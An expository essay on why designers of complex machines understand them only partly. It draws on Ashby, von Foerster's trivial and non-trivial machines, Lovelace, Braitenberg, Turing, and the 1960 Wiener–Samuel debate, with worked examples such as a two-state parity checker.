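# Why designers' understanding of complex artificial systems remains partial

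## Machines, their internal states, and what a designer can know about them

A designer chooses a machine's parts and how they fit together, and usually knows more about the machine than anyone else does. Yet a designer who knows every part may still be unable to predict what the finished machine will do next, or explain why it did what it has just done. Researchers studied this problem in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things that took shape in the 1940s and 1950s. Mathematicians encountered it in computer programs whose behaviour no general procedure can predict, and philosophers of science in large simulations. It has returned with neural networks, because an automatic search, rather than a person, determines their detailed workings.

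Size is only part of the difficulty. In *Anecdotes* (2013), Stuart Umpleby recalls the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby puzzling for hours at his kitchen table over a small box that he had built himself. This is odd, because Ashby argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that the behaviour of a whole is fixed and can be predicted if the behaviour of each part is completely known and the parts are joined in a known pattern. His puzzlement raises the question of what he was missing.

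Ashby (1903–1972) was English and spent most of his career working and doing research in psychiatric hospitals. He wrote two of the founding books of cybernetics. According to its preface, the second, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), aims to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism "of fearful complexity". Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002) was a physicist from Vienna who moved to the United States in 1949. He worked on electron tubes at the University of Illinois while editing the proceedings of the New York meetings where the early cyberneticians argued. In his essay collection *Understanding Understanding* (2003), von Foerster recalls that after a sabbatical in 1957 he started the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois with a little seed money from the tube laboratory's backers. Ashby joined him there at the start of the 1960s and stayed until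 he retired in 1970.

### Input, output and internal state

An input is anything done to a machine that affects its behaviour, and an output is anything about the machine that an observer watches for a response. Ashby gives the example of a ship's engineer, who sits in front of levers (the inputs) and dials (the outputs). Every real object has an indefinitely large number of possible inputs and outputs, so somebody has to choose which ones count. A person who studies a radio through its knobs and its sound has decided to ignore its temperature.

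Inputs and outputs are often not enough to account for what a machine does. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* illustrates this with a pendulum 40 cm long. An experimenter pulls it 30° to one side, lets it go, and records its position every quarter of a second: 30°, then 10°, then 24° on the other side. To check the last step, the experimenter releases the pendulum from 10°. A quarter of a second later it is at 3° on the same side. The same position has led to two different results, which seem contradictory until the experimenter considers velocity as well as position. The pendulum was already moving when it passed 10° in the first run, but it started from rest in the second.

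A machine's internal state is whatever it carries over from its past that affects its next response, such as the pendulum's velocity. It need not be mysterious or hidden. Ashby describes a calculator that will print a 1 or a 2 depending on how a spot on a magnetic tape is magnetised. An operator set the spot's magnetisation ten minutes ago by either closing a switch or leaving it open. An observer who can see the tape explains the printed figure by the tape's present state. An observer who cannot see the tape has to refer to what happened to the switch ten minutes ago, and will insist that the machine has a memory. Both are right, and Ashby draws the general rule that when part of a determinate system is out of sight, an observer may be able to make the system predictable again by taking its history into account.

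A transition table is the full list that gives, for each internal state and each input, the output and the next state. Von Foerster pictures a machine of this sort as two small computers and a store. The store holds the present state, call it *z*. When an input *x* arrives, one computer works out the output and the other works out the new state, which then replaces the old one in the store:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *z*)

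*z*′ = *g*(*x*, *z*)

Here *y* is the output and *z*′ is the next state. The functions *f* and *g* together are the transition table in another notation. The loop through the store separates such a device from a plain converter of inputs into outputs, and it is the basis of von Foerster's distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines.

A black box is a system that someone studies only through its inputs and outputs. The term describes a person's access to the system, so the same device can be a black box to its user but not to a mechanic who has opened it. Ashby developed a theory of what an observer can and cannot learn from inputs and outputs alone.

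### A machine with two states

A very small machine can show how inputs, internal states and outputs are related. Its inputs and outputs are each 0 or 1, and it has two internal states, A and B. In state A it repeats its input, and in state B it gives the opposite. An input of 1 switches the state after the machine gives its output, while an input of 0 leaves the state unchanged. Its full transition table has four lines.

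| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | A |
| A | 1 | 1 | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | B |
| B | 1 | 0 | A |

Suppose the machine starts in state A and receives the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The first 1 makes it output 1 and move to state B. The second 1 makes it output 0 and return to A. The 0 that follows makes it output 0 and stay in A. The next 1 makes it output 1 and move to B again, where the final 0 makes it output 1.

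| Step | State before | Input | Output | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | B |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | A |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0 | A |
| 4 | A | 1 | 1 | B |
| 5 | B | 0 | 1 | B |

The outputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The input 1 occurred three times and produced 1, 0 and 1, while the input 0 occurred twice and produced 0 and 1. Nothing in the machine is left to chance, and it will always give these five outputs if it starts in state A and receives the same five inputs. But someone who watched only the inputs and outputs might well suspect a loose wire or a hidden source of randomness.

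The machine seems to change its rule as it runs, from "repeat" to "reverse" and back. Thomas Fischer (2014) similarly says that operations can leave traces in a system's internal state, so that the system in effect becomes a different system with each operation. This describes quite well how the machine looks to a user, but a more useful description for a designer goes back to a 1962 paper by Ashby, which Cosma Shalizi summarises in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. If a rule seems to change with the current state, the real rule is a longer one that includes the state and does not change. In the small machine, that longer rule is the four-line table. The table stays the same while the machine runs, and only the line in use varies.

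### Determined and predictable

A machine's next step is determined if the machine's rule fixes it. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* calls a machine determinate if its circumstances and present state together allow only one next state. A step is predictable if someone can say beforehand what it will be. Whether a step is determined depends only on the machine, but whether it is predictable also depends on what the person has seen, what they can calculate, and how much time they have.

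The most famous statement of determinism conflated it with predictability. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things at one instant, and was powerful enough to analyse these data. Nothing in the future would be uncertain to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes the passage to separate the two ideas. On its definition, determinism holds if the way things are at one time, together with natural law, fixes the way things go afterwards, whether or not anyone can calculate the result. Studies of chaos, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones, show that even a limited part of a determined world may be unpredictable for any reasonable finite predictor. For such predictors, the entry concludes, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

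Something can be usefully predictable without being determined. Ashby's example is the roulette wheel. Nobody can predict the next colour, but the probability of red stays at about a half, so a person can predict that probability instead.

Calling a machine with inputs determined is a conditional claim about each step. The small machine's table fixes its answer given the next input, but it doesn't determine which input comes next, because whoever is pressing the buttons chooses that. The machine can therefore be determined without its whole future being settled when it leaves the workshop.

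### Four kinds of designer's knowledge

Laplace's intelligence needed the laws, the state of things at one moment, and the ability to work out what follows. A designer may have any of these without the others. Being able to explain is a further kind of knowledge, and having all three of the others does not guarantee it.

Knowing a machine's construction means knowing its parts, how they are joined, and the rule they follow as a result. For the small machine, these could be a relay that flips whenever a 1 arrives, a lamp for the output, the wiring between them, and the four-line table. This is usually what people mean when they say that a designer knows the machine.

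Knowing how a machine is built does not tell the builder its present state, because the state changes while the construction stays the same. Suppose the builder leaves the box on a bench overnight and a colleague plays with the buttons. In the morning the builder still has the complete table but cannot say what the next 1 will produce, because the answer is 1 if the box is in A and 0 if it is in B. The builder can still predict that two 0s in a row will get the same answer twice and that two 1s in a row will get opposite answers, whatever the state. A single 0 also reveals the state without changing it, since the answer is 0 in A and 1 in B. The colleague could also have counted the 1s. If the box was in A in the evening, an even number of 1s has left it in A and an odd number has left it in B. This is a minimal case of Ashby's rule about history. The builder needs a test or a record to find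 the state, because the wiring diagram does not show it.

Knowledge of the consequences is knowledge of what the machine will do over time, given a particular series of inputs. With the table and the starting state, the builder can work this out for five inputs by looking up five lines. But there are 32 possible series of five inputs, and over a million of twenty. The builder can write down the table's four lines without thinking of all these cases, even though the lines determine what the machine does in every one.

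The same gap exists in older sciences. Ashby remarks in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that Newton's theory solves all problems of gravitation in principle, but that in Ashby's day applying it to half a dozen bodies was prohibitively laborious, while astrophysicists wanted to ask about clusters of 20,000 stars. He adds that if a beginner asked what such a cluster will do, the full answer would fill many volumes with numbers, and the beginner would then realise they had wanted to know something simpler, such as whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread into a disc.

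Someone with a complete list of consequences may still lack knowledge of the explanation, which is the ability to say why the machine behaves as it does, in terms that a person can grasp and use on new cases. The small machine has a very good explanation that is not visible in the way it was described. If A is written as 0 and B as 1, every line of the table gives an output of 0 when the state and the input are equal and 1 when they differ, and the next state is always the same as the output. Von Foerster's two computers are therefore doing the same calculation. If the machine started in A, its output is 1 whenever the number of 1s received so far is odd, and 0 whenever that number is even. The machine is a parity checker, a device that engineers use to catch errors in transmitted data.

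With that sentence, a person can skip the table. If 501 of a thousand inputs were 1s, they know the last output was 1 without tracing a thousand steps. The sentence also works for someone who has never heard of states A and B and doesn't know whether the box contains a relay or a computer chip. Such a person can explain what the box does and work out the consequences without knowing how it is built. Conversely, a builder with a second, identical box set to the same state can predict exactly what the original will do by trying any series of inputs on the copy first, without ever seeing the pattern.

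Even here, the explanation depends somewhat on who is asking. An electrician who asks why the box answered 1 to that last 0 may want to hear that the relay had closed, a programmer that the box was in state B, and a user that the count of 1s was odd. All three answers are true. A builder who set out to make a box that alternates between repeating and reversing its input could give the first two immediately, but might own the box for years before noticing the third.

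## The argument that whoever builds a machine must understand it

The builder of the parity checker chose its relay, its lamp and its wiring, so it seems odd that the same person could own the box for years without noticing what it computes. It seems odd because of an argument that people rarely write out, since every part of it looks obvious. This is the maker's argument:

1. The designer chose, or at least knows, every part of the machine and every rule that the parts follow.
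2. The parts, the rules, the starting state and the inputs together fix everything the machine does.
3. Whoever knows these premises knows what follows from them.
4. Knowing what a system does amounts to understanding it.

The conclusion is that the designer understands the machine.

Only step 2 is about the machine itself. It is close to Ashby's principle about parts and wholes, and most critics of the maker's argument accept it. The other three steps are claims that the designer knows the construction (step 1), knows the consequences (step 3) and has the explanation (step 4).

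The argument doesn't establish that the designer knows the machine's present state. Step 2 requires knowledge of the starting state and the inputs, but step 1 covers only the parts and the rules. A defender can close this gap by assuming that the designer has kept a full record. Keeping such a record is easy for a box on a bench but much harder for a machine that strangers have used for years.

The main difficulties for the argument affect different steps.

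| Difficulty | Step it attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An internal state that changes with use | 1 | Knowing the parts and rules does not include knowing the present state |
| Wiring left partly to chance, as in some of Ashby's machines | 1 | The designer did not choose it |
| Undecidable questions, which no single procedure answers correctly in every case | 3 | The premises fix the answer, but no general method finds it |
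| A very large number of parts | 3 | Working out the consequences takes too long |
| Large programs and simulations | 1 and 3 | Many people wrote them, and nobody can follow every step |
| Trained systems, whose details come from an automatic search on data | 1 and 4 | Nobody chose the details, and reading them may not explain the behaviour |

### Vico and Lovelace

The best-known philosophical ancestor of the argument is a principle of Giambattista Vico. In *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians* (1710), he held that the true and the made are interchangeable. He argued that to know something is to know how it comes about, and that only its maker knows that fully. On this view, people can know geometry with certainty because they make its points and lines by defining them, but only God has such knowledge of nature. In his later *New Science*, Vico added human history to what people can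 know in this way, because people made their own laws and institutions.

This argument is weaker for engineers than it seems. A geometer's point has only the properties that follow from its definition, but a person who builds a relay did not make copper or magnetism, and the relay may stick. Vico thought mechanics less certain than geometry. A computer program is closer to geometry, since its instructions have the effects that someone defined for them, at least while the hardware works. But even in geometry and arithmetic, people can define something and know little of what follows from the definition. Greek mathematicians could define the prime numbers in a sentence, but nobody proved the rule for how primes thin out among larger numbers until 1896.

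In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, and added long notes of her own. In a famous passage in the last note, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to *originate* anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers usually shorten this to the claim that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do.

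Her remark supports steps 1 and 2. It is much less clear that she also accepted step 3, because knowing how to order a calculation is different from knowing its result. The same note sets out, operation by operation, how the engine could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions found in many parts of mathematics. She had told Babbage that she wanted an example of something the engine could work out without a person working it out first. She therefore expected to learn things from a machine that did exactly as she ordered.

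### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

The strongest modern support for the maker's argument comes from Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist and cyberneticist (Smart, *Planet Braitenberg*, 2020). His book *Vehicles* (1984) is a series of thought experiments about little carts with sensors and motors. Shalizi points out in a review that all of them could be built, and that people did build some very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s. Braitenberg writes that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves", which is almost Lovelace's position. From the carts he drew his "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page by a programmer who wrote a simulator for the carts, explains that guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating one that produces that behaviour.

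Braitenberg's second vehicle shows why. It has a light sensor at each front corner, wired to the motor of the rear wheel on the same side, and more light makes the motor run faster. Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the right, so that the right sensor reads 3 and the left one reads 1. If each wheel's speed equals the reading that drives it, the right wheel turns at 3 and the left at 1, so the cart swings left, away from the lamp. If the builder crosses the two wires, the left wheel turns at 3 and the right at 1, so the cart swings towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Braitenberg says that a spectator would call the first cart a coward and the second aggressive. The builder can explain the difference in a sentence because only the wiring has changed.

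Someone who has only watched the first cart turn away can't tell how it is wired. It could have straight wires, or it could have crossed wires that slow the motors, so that each wheel runs at 4 minus the reading of the sensor on the opposite side. With readings of 3 and 1, both designs turn the left wheel at 1 and the right at 3. To tell them apart, the observer has to change something. If the lamp moves closer and the readings rise to 3.5 and 1.5, the straight-wired cart runs its wheels at 1.5 and 3.5, while the cross-wired cart runs them at 0.5 and 2.5. Both still turn left, but the first has sped up and the second has slowed down. An observer who thought of this test could rule out one of the two designs, but others would remain, such as a cart with a camera and a program that plans a route into the dark.

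Braitenberg explains why analysing a machine takes more effort than building one by comparing analysis to induction and building to deduction. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010) quotes him as saying that in induction "one has to search for the way", whereas deduction follows a straightforward path. An observer has to search among possible mechanisms, while the builder already has the right one.

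Dawson and colleagues also give a biological case in which building a machine led to a better explanation than observation had. Female crickets find mates by following the male's song, and they stop following it properly if its frequency or rhythm is wrong. Researchers typically assumed that a female needed one mechanism to locate the song and others to analyse it. Barbara Webb and her colleagues built robots that turned towards a song using a circuit of only four artificial neurons. Two of the neurons each received sound from one side, excited the motor neuron on that side and inhibited the other motor neuron. The robot found the song and also behaved as though it were analysing it, although no part of the circuit was built to do so. Webb's group knew without any experiment that their robot had no separate song analyser, because they had designed the circuit themselves. This doesn't prove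 that crickets use the same circuit.

Makers therefore often have a large advantage over observers, but the law doesn't show that they know everything that follows from their designs. Braitenberg's fourth vehicle differs from the second only in that a motor speeds up with more light up to a certain point and then slows down again. He tells readers that they will have a hard time imagining the variety of things such vehicles do. Each step from structure to behaviour may be straightforward for the builder, but there may still be too many steps to follow in the head. Dawson and colleagues recommend building first and then watching to see whether the result does anything surprising, which would be pointless if step 3 were true.

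Invention is easiest when the inventor doesn't need a particular behaviour. Braitenberg could connect the wires, see what happened and name the result. An engineer who needs a cart to circle a lamp from one metre away has to find a structure that produces that behaviour, and so faces much the same difficulty as an observer trying to work out a machine's structure from what it does.

### Turing's reply to Lovelace

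Alan Turing, who had helped found the theory of computing in the 1930s, answered a version of Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), namely that a machine can never take us by surprise. He first replied that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency", and explained that he often did not calculate carefully enough to know what to expect. For example, he might assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result.

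Turing's surprises are rather weak evidence against the maker's argument, because they came from his own carelessness and a more patient engineer would have had fewer of them. He also saw that a critic would give the machine no credit for them. But his more general point directly contradicts step 3. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that when a mind learns a fact, it learns all the consequences at once. He said this assumption is often useful but false.

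A defender could reply that the designer is able to work out the consequences, even without having done so yet. This makes step 3 more plausible, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the designer could understand the machine given enough time and care, not that the designer understands it now. Unlike Laplace's intelligence, an engineer who has to decide this afternoon whether to switch the machine on needs this distinction.

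Later in the same paper Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then teaching it. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, while still being able to predict its behaviour to some extent. The teacher might be unable to explain an answer the machine gave. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment and manages it only with a struggle.

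Turing noticed that learning seems to conflict with step 2. If fixed rules determine how a machine will react whatever happens to it, it is unclear how its rules can change. He answered that the rules that change during learning are less ambitious and hold only for a time. This answer works in the same way as Ashby's longer rule, so step 2 holds for a learning machine. Its designer can know all the permanent rules, but the temporary ones depend on what the machine has learnt, and they do much to shape what it does on a given day.

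### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Ten years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had named cybernetics, began the same dispute in the journal *Science* with an engineer who had built a learning machine. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it.

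Wiener conceded that people may well be able, in principle, to understand the behaviour of any machine they can make, sooner or later. But he argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, by which time criticism is useless. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees. To prevent disasters, he concluded, understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

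Wiener's other reason was that machines can learn. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight. A learning machine periodically reviews its past games and looks for the weights that best fit the games that were won. Suppose a move wins one piece but loses three units of mobility, and the designer has set the weights at 5 for a piece and 1 for mobility. The move scores 2. If the machine later lowers the weight of a piece to 2, the same move scores −1, and the machine will avoid a move that its designer would have expected it to make. Wiener reported that such machines could clearly beat their programmers at checkers (draughts) after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that they escape "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

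The victories are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a machine can outdo its maker at a task the maker understands perfectly, as any pocket calculator does. The changed weights are better evidence, because the designer did not choose them. Even so, a programmer in 1960 could have regained the knowledge that step 1 requires by printing out a checkers machine's weights and reading them. Finding out why a lower weight for pieces had won more games would have taken longer.

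Wiener's more lasting point was that programming of this kind removes from the minds of designer and operator an "effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Without that understanding, they may not know that they should intervene, even if they can. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense their own position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

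Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who wrote the best-known learning program for checkers, replied that September. In the extract on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, except for the occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones it derives by the programmer's rules, and that it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. He writes that to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

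Samuel also answered Wiener's worry about speed. People already rely on machines they cannot interfere with, such as a thermostat that runs while they sleep. They have to set it to the right temperature, but they need not fear that it will come to prefer another one.

Samuel's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machines acquire wills of their own. It also defends step 2, and much of step 1, for programs that people write. But Wiener had claimed that designers lose their understanding, and a designer can fail to understand a machine that has no will. Samuel's argument also depends on the phrase "put in", which can mean two things. A programmer who writes a faulty instruction has put the fault in, and the computer that carries it out is not malfunctioning. In that sense everything a program does was put in, including what the programmer never intended. If "put in" means put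 in knowingly, the claim is false of any program with an undiscovered fault. The same problem applies to the subsidiary intentions, because a person can write the rules for deriving them without knowing which ones the machine will derive.

The thermostat is a poor comparison for a similar reason. Its owner doesn't need to worry about it because one short sentence describes everything it will do. Wiener worried about machines for which nobody had such a description, or would have one in time.

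Long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that computers had contributed a great deal to human progress. He was judging how much harm computers had done by then, and people can benefit for decades from machines they only partly understand.

Samuel's 1960 reply allowed for one apparent exception, the large networks of artificial neurons that some researchers hoped to build. He accepted that nobody would know the internal connections of such a network, so its precise behaviour would be unpredictable and might be dangerous. The largest network anyone could then build was closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and he did not think it much of a threat. He added that if practical machines of this type ever arrived, people would have to examine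 them much more closely than he or Wiener had been able to.

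## Von Foerster's trivial and non-trivial machines

Wiener's checkers player was hard to follow because its weights changed as it gained experience. A machine that learns nothing can also be hard to follow if using it changes its internal state. Von Foerster used the word "machine" for a well-defined rule, which an assembly of cogwheels and levers may embody, and he divided machines into two kinds. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine's output also depends on an internal state that its operation changes.

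Glanville (2003), in *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air*, credits von Foerster with inventing the non-trivial machine and traces it to his essay *Molecular Ethology* (1970). But Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, identifies it with a type of switching circuit that George Mealy described in 1955. Mealy's article was about how to design "sequential" circuits, which have several internal states, unlike "combinational" circuits, which have one. Engineers were therefore deliberately making non-trivial machines, though perhaps not under that name, well before von Foerster used them as examples of unpredictability.

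### Four properties

In his 1993 lecture in honour of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, von Foerster lists four properties of each kind of machine. The lists below are from the English text.

| | Trivial machine | Non-trivial machine |
|---|---|---|
| i | synthetically determined | synthetically determined |
| ii | independent of the past | dependent on the past |
| iii | analytically determinable | analytically determinable |
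| iv | predictable | unpredictable |

A machine is synthetically determined if its construction fixes how it works. The claim that machines are synthetically determined is nearly the same as step 2 of the maker's argument, and von Foerster accepts it for both trivial and non-trivial machines. A machine is analytically determinable if an outsider can work out its rule by trying inputs and recording outputs.

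"Analytically determinable" appears in both columns, which is odd because von Foerster has just told his audience that the decisive point of the lecture is that the "analytical problem" is unsolvable in principle. If non-trivial machines were analytically determinable, an outsider could work out such a machine's rule and would then need only its present state to predict it. But straight after the definition, von Foerster calculates how many non-trivial machines there are, to show that an outsider could never find the right one. Later he says of machines whose output becomes their next input that "one cannot analytically determine how this system operates".

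Two of his earlier essays describe these machines without the four-part list, and both suggest that the second "analytically determinable" is a mistake. *Perception of the Future and the Future of Perception* (1972) describes non-trivial machines as deterministic but unpredictable "for all practical reasons". In *Molecular Ethology*, the outputs are unpredictable until someone specifies the internal states. Fischer also takes von Foerster to mean that an observer cannot determine a non-trivial machine by analysis. The argument clearly needs this reading, and the English text most likely lost a "not" or a prefix in translation or printing.

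It is less clear how strong the corrected claim should be. Von Foerster compares the analytical problem to the halting problem in computer science, which no general method can solve. He then settles for showing a weaker, practical claim, that even a fairly simple non-trivial machine would take more money and time to analyse than anyone could supply. This is false of the simplest non-trivial machines. The parity checker is one, yet an outsider who knew that it had only two states could work out its table in a few minutes.

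### The anagram machine

Von Foerster's main example of a trivial machine uses a four-letter alphabet and turns A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A. He calls such a replacement an anagram, and says that as a boy he and his girlfriend agreed on one for their love letters so that their parents couldn't read them.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 machines of this sort, because A can become any of the four letters, B any of the remaining three, and so on. To identify the machine, an outsider types A and gets B, which leaves six candidates. Typing B and getting C leaves two, and typing C and getting D leaves one. Von Foerster allows four trials, but the fourth is only a check, since D has to become the remaining letter. The outsider can then predict every output. Von Foerster says that another trivial machine, which adds 2 to any number, would still turn 5 into 7 after a million years on a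 shelf.

This test no longer works if the machine has a second internal state. Suppose the machine moves each letter one place along the alphabet in state 1, as before, and two places in state 2. Typing C switches the state after the machine gives its output, and the other letters do not change it.

| State | A becomes | B becomes | C becomes | D becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D | A |
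| 2 | C | D | A | B |

If the machine starts in state 1 and the outsider types A, B, C and D, the outputs are B, C, D and B. No anagram could give this result, because B appears twice and A not at all. An outsider who typed only A and B, however often, would see nothing unusual.

Von Foerster was inconsistent about what changes the state. Fischer points out that in the essays of 1970 and 1984 the next state depends on the previous state and the input, while in the 1972 essay the machine's previous output determines how it will react. If the previous output were the whole of the internal state, an outsider could tell the state from the last letter that appeared. Four possible previous outputs and four possible inputs make 16 combinations, so a table of 16 entries would describe the anagram machine completely. The analytical problem is hard only if the outsider can't see the state.

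### Counting the machines

Von Foerster supports his claim with two formulas. Let *n* be the number of input symbols, and let the machine have the same number of output symbols. A trivial machine needs a table with one entry for each input, and each entry can be any of *n* outputs, so there are

*n* × *n* × ... × *n* = *n*ⁿ

possible trivial machines. For four letters this gives 4⁴ = 256. The number is larger than 24 because it includes machines that aren't anagrams, such as one that turns every letter into A.

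A machine with *z* internal states needs such a table for each state, which makes *n* × *z* entries. Each entry can be any of *n* outputs, so the number of non-trivial machines is *n* to the power *nz*. The table above has eight entries, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to fill it in. Von Foerster then gives the machine 24 states, because there are 24 anagrams for it to switch between. This makes 96 entries and about 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ machines. That figure is too high for his example, since the formula allows a state to hold any of the 256 trivial machines. If every state has to hold an anagram, there are 24²⁴ possibilities, or about 1.3 × 10³³.

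Von Foerster imagines someone testing one candidate every microsecond, and says that all the time since the world began would not be enough. At that rate, testing 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ candidates would take more than 10³⁴ times the age of the universe. He calls such a problem "transcomputational", meaning that it has an answer but no computer could reach it with the time and resources available. (The word is usually associated with a physical limit on computing that Hans Bremermann proposed.) Von Foerster's comparison assumes that the outsider must test the candidates one at a time, but a good experimenter might do better.

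The lecture also sets a maximum for the number of states. In each state, the machine behaves like one particular trivial machine, and there are only *n*ⁿ different trivial machines. Von Foerster argues that any further state would repeat one of them and so be redundant. For four letters the maximum is 256 states, which gives 4¹⁰²⁴ = 2²⁰⁴⁸ machines. He puts this at about 10⁶²⁰, though it is closer to 10⁶¹⁶.

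These formulas count only the rules for choosing an output. A non-trivial machine also needs a rule for choosing its next state, and two machines with identical output tables can behave quite differently if their states change differently. In *Molecular Ethology*, von Foerster counts 256 possible output rules and 65,536 possible rules for changing state for a machine with a two-valued input, a two-valued output and four states. Any output rule can be combined with any rule for changing state, so there are almost 17 million complete tables. For the four-letter machine with 24 states, each of the 96 combinations of state and input can lead to any of 24 next states. This multiplies the number of tables by about 3 × 10¹³², giving a total of about 2 × 10¹⁹⁰. Many of these tables describe machines that behave alike, since exchanging the names of two states changes the table but not the behaviour.

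The omission makes most of von Foerster's numbers too small, so his conclusion that they are enormous still holds. But it undermines his maximum number of states. With 0 and 1 as the only symbols, there are four trivial machines: one repeats its input, one reverses it, one always gives 0 and one always gives 1. By his argument, a non-trivial machine with these symbols could use at most four states. But a counter that gives 0 for nine inputs and 1 for the tenth, then starts again, needs ten. In nine of those states it behaves like the trivial machine that always gives 0, yet an observer can tell the nine apart by counting the inputs until the 1 appears.

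### Trivialisation

Von Foerster thought that people want trivial machines and go to great lengths to get them. They expect a toaster to toast and a car to respond to its driver in the same way every day. If the car doesn't start one morning, perhaps because it has run out of petrol, the owner is outraged. In von Foerster's words, the car has "revealed for a moment its true nature" as a non-trivial machine. In the lecture he jokes that a car's warranty is a certificate of triviality and that the mechanic who repairs it is a "trivializateur". He gives farming as an early success, because it made part of nature predictable enough that tilling the ground today brings bread later.

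He called this process trivialisation, and he objected strongly to applying it to people. In one of his examples, a child who says that 2 times 3 is "green" has to learn to say "six". In another, a teacher asks when Napoleon was born and a pupil answers "seven years before the Declaration of Independence". This is correct, since Napoleon was born in 1769, but the teacher marks it wrong because it isn't the expected answer. Von Foerster concludes that a perfect score in a test shows perfect trivialisation. He wanted schools to ask "legitimate" questions, meaning those that nobody yet knows the answer to.

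The Napoleon example is a fair complaint about bad marking, but reliable answers don't show that a pupil has become a trivial machine. A pupil who reliably answers "six" may still be unpredictable about everything else. Von Foerster's own model of animal training in *Molecular Ethology* supports this criticism. An animal in a maze can turn left, where it gets a shock, or right, where it gets food. It has eight internal states, and turns left in states 1 to 4 and right in states 5 to 8. A shock moves it to the next state, while food leaves its state unchanged. An animal that starts in state 1 therefore gets four shocks, reaches state 5, and turns right from then on.

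Although von Foerster says that the animal has now become a trivial machine, training did not change its rule or remove any of its states. In his table, a shock in state 8 takes the animal back to state 1. If the experimenter puts the food on the left and the shock on the right, an animal in state 5 will get four more shocks, return to state 1 and turn left from then on. A designer who had the table would know that the animal looked trivial only because nothing in the maze was changing its state any more.

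### Randomness and chaos

The maze also shows how a non-trivial machine can appear random. If all eight starting states are equally likely, an observer who does not know the starting state will find that the chance of a right turn is 4/8 on the first run, 5/8 on the second, then 6/8, 7/8 and finally 1. Von Foerster complains that psychologists who favoured statistical theories of learning treated such changing probabilities as a first principle. In his model they follow from the table and the observer's ignorance of the starting state.

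In a truly random machine, the state and the input together do not determine the output. Someone with two identical copies of a machine can test for this by starting both in the same state and giving them the same inputs. The outputs will always match if the machines are non-trivial, but will eventually differ if they are random. The test may be useless to an outsider who cannot put both machines in the same state.

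Chaos is different again, though von Foerster discusses it in the same lecture. He considers machines that receive their own output as their next input. Some settle down. Pressing a calculator's square-root button repeatedly, starting from 16, gives 4, 2, 1.414, 1.189 and so on, until the display stays at 1. Other rules produce a series of values that never repeats. An observer who tries to restart such a series from one of its values gets a different series, because in a chaotic system a tiny error in the starting value grows. For example, if a rule doubles a number and drops any whole part of the result, two starting values that differ by 0.0001 will be about 0.4 apart after twelve steps.

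A machine with finitely many states can't do this. If a machine with 24 states receives the same letter repeatedly, it must return to an earlier state within 24 steps, and from then on its outputs repeat. Its builder also doesn't have to measure the state to ever more decimal places, since there are only 24 possible states. A single mistake can still be serious. Someone who misses one of the 1s that go into the parity checker will be wrong about every output after it, until another mistake cancels the first.

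The square-root example also shows that an observer may be able to predict a machine without being able to analyse it. Repeated fourth, tenth and hundredth roots also end at 1, so an observer who sees only the steady 1 can predict the next output but can't tell which calculation the machine is doing. Von Foerster takes this as evidence that analysis is impossible in principle, but it shows only that the final value is poor evidence. An observer who had seen 16 turn into 4 would have known that the machine wasn't taking fourth roots.

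### A clock, a reset button and a large trivial machine

The four properties do not always go together. A striking clock receives the same input each time, the passing of another hour, but gives twelve different outputs in turn. It is non-trivial because its operation changes its internal state, so the number of strokes depends on how many hours have passed since someone set it. Yet its output is predictable, since anyone who has just heard it strike four knows that it will strike five next.

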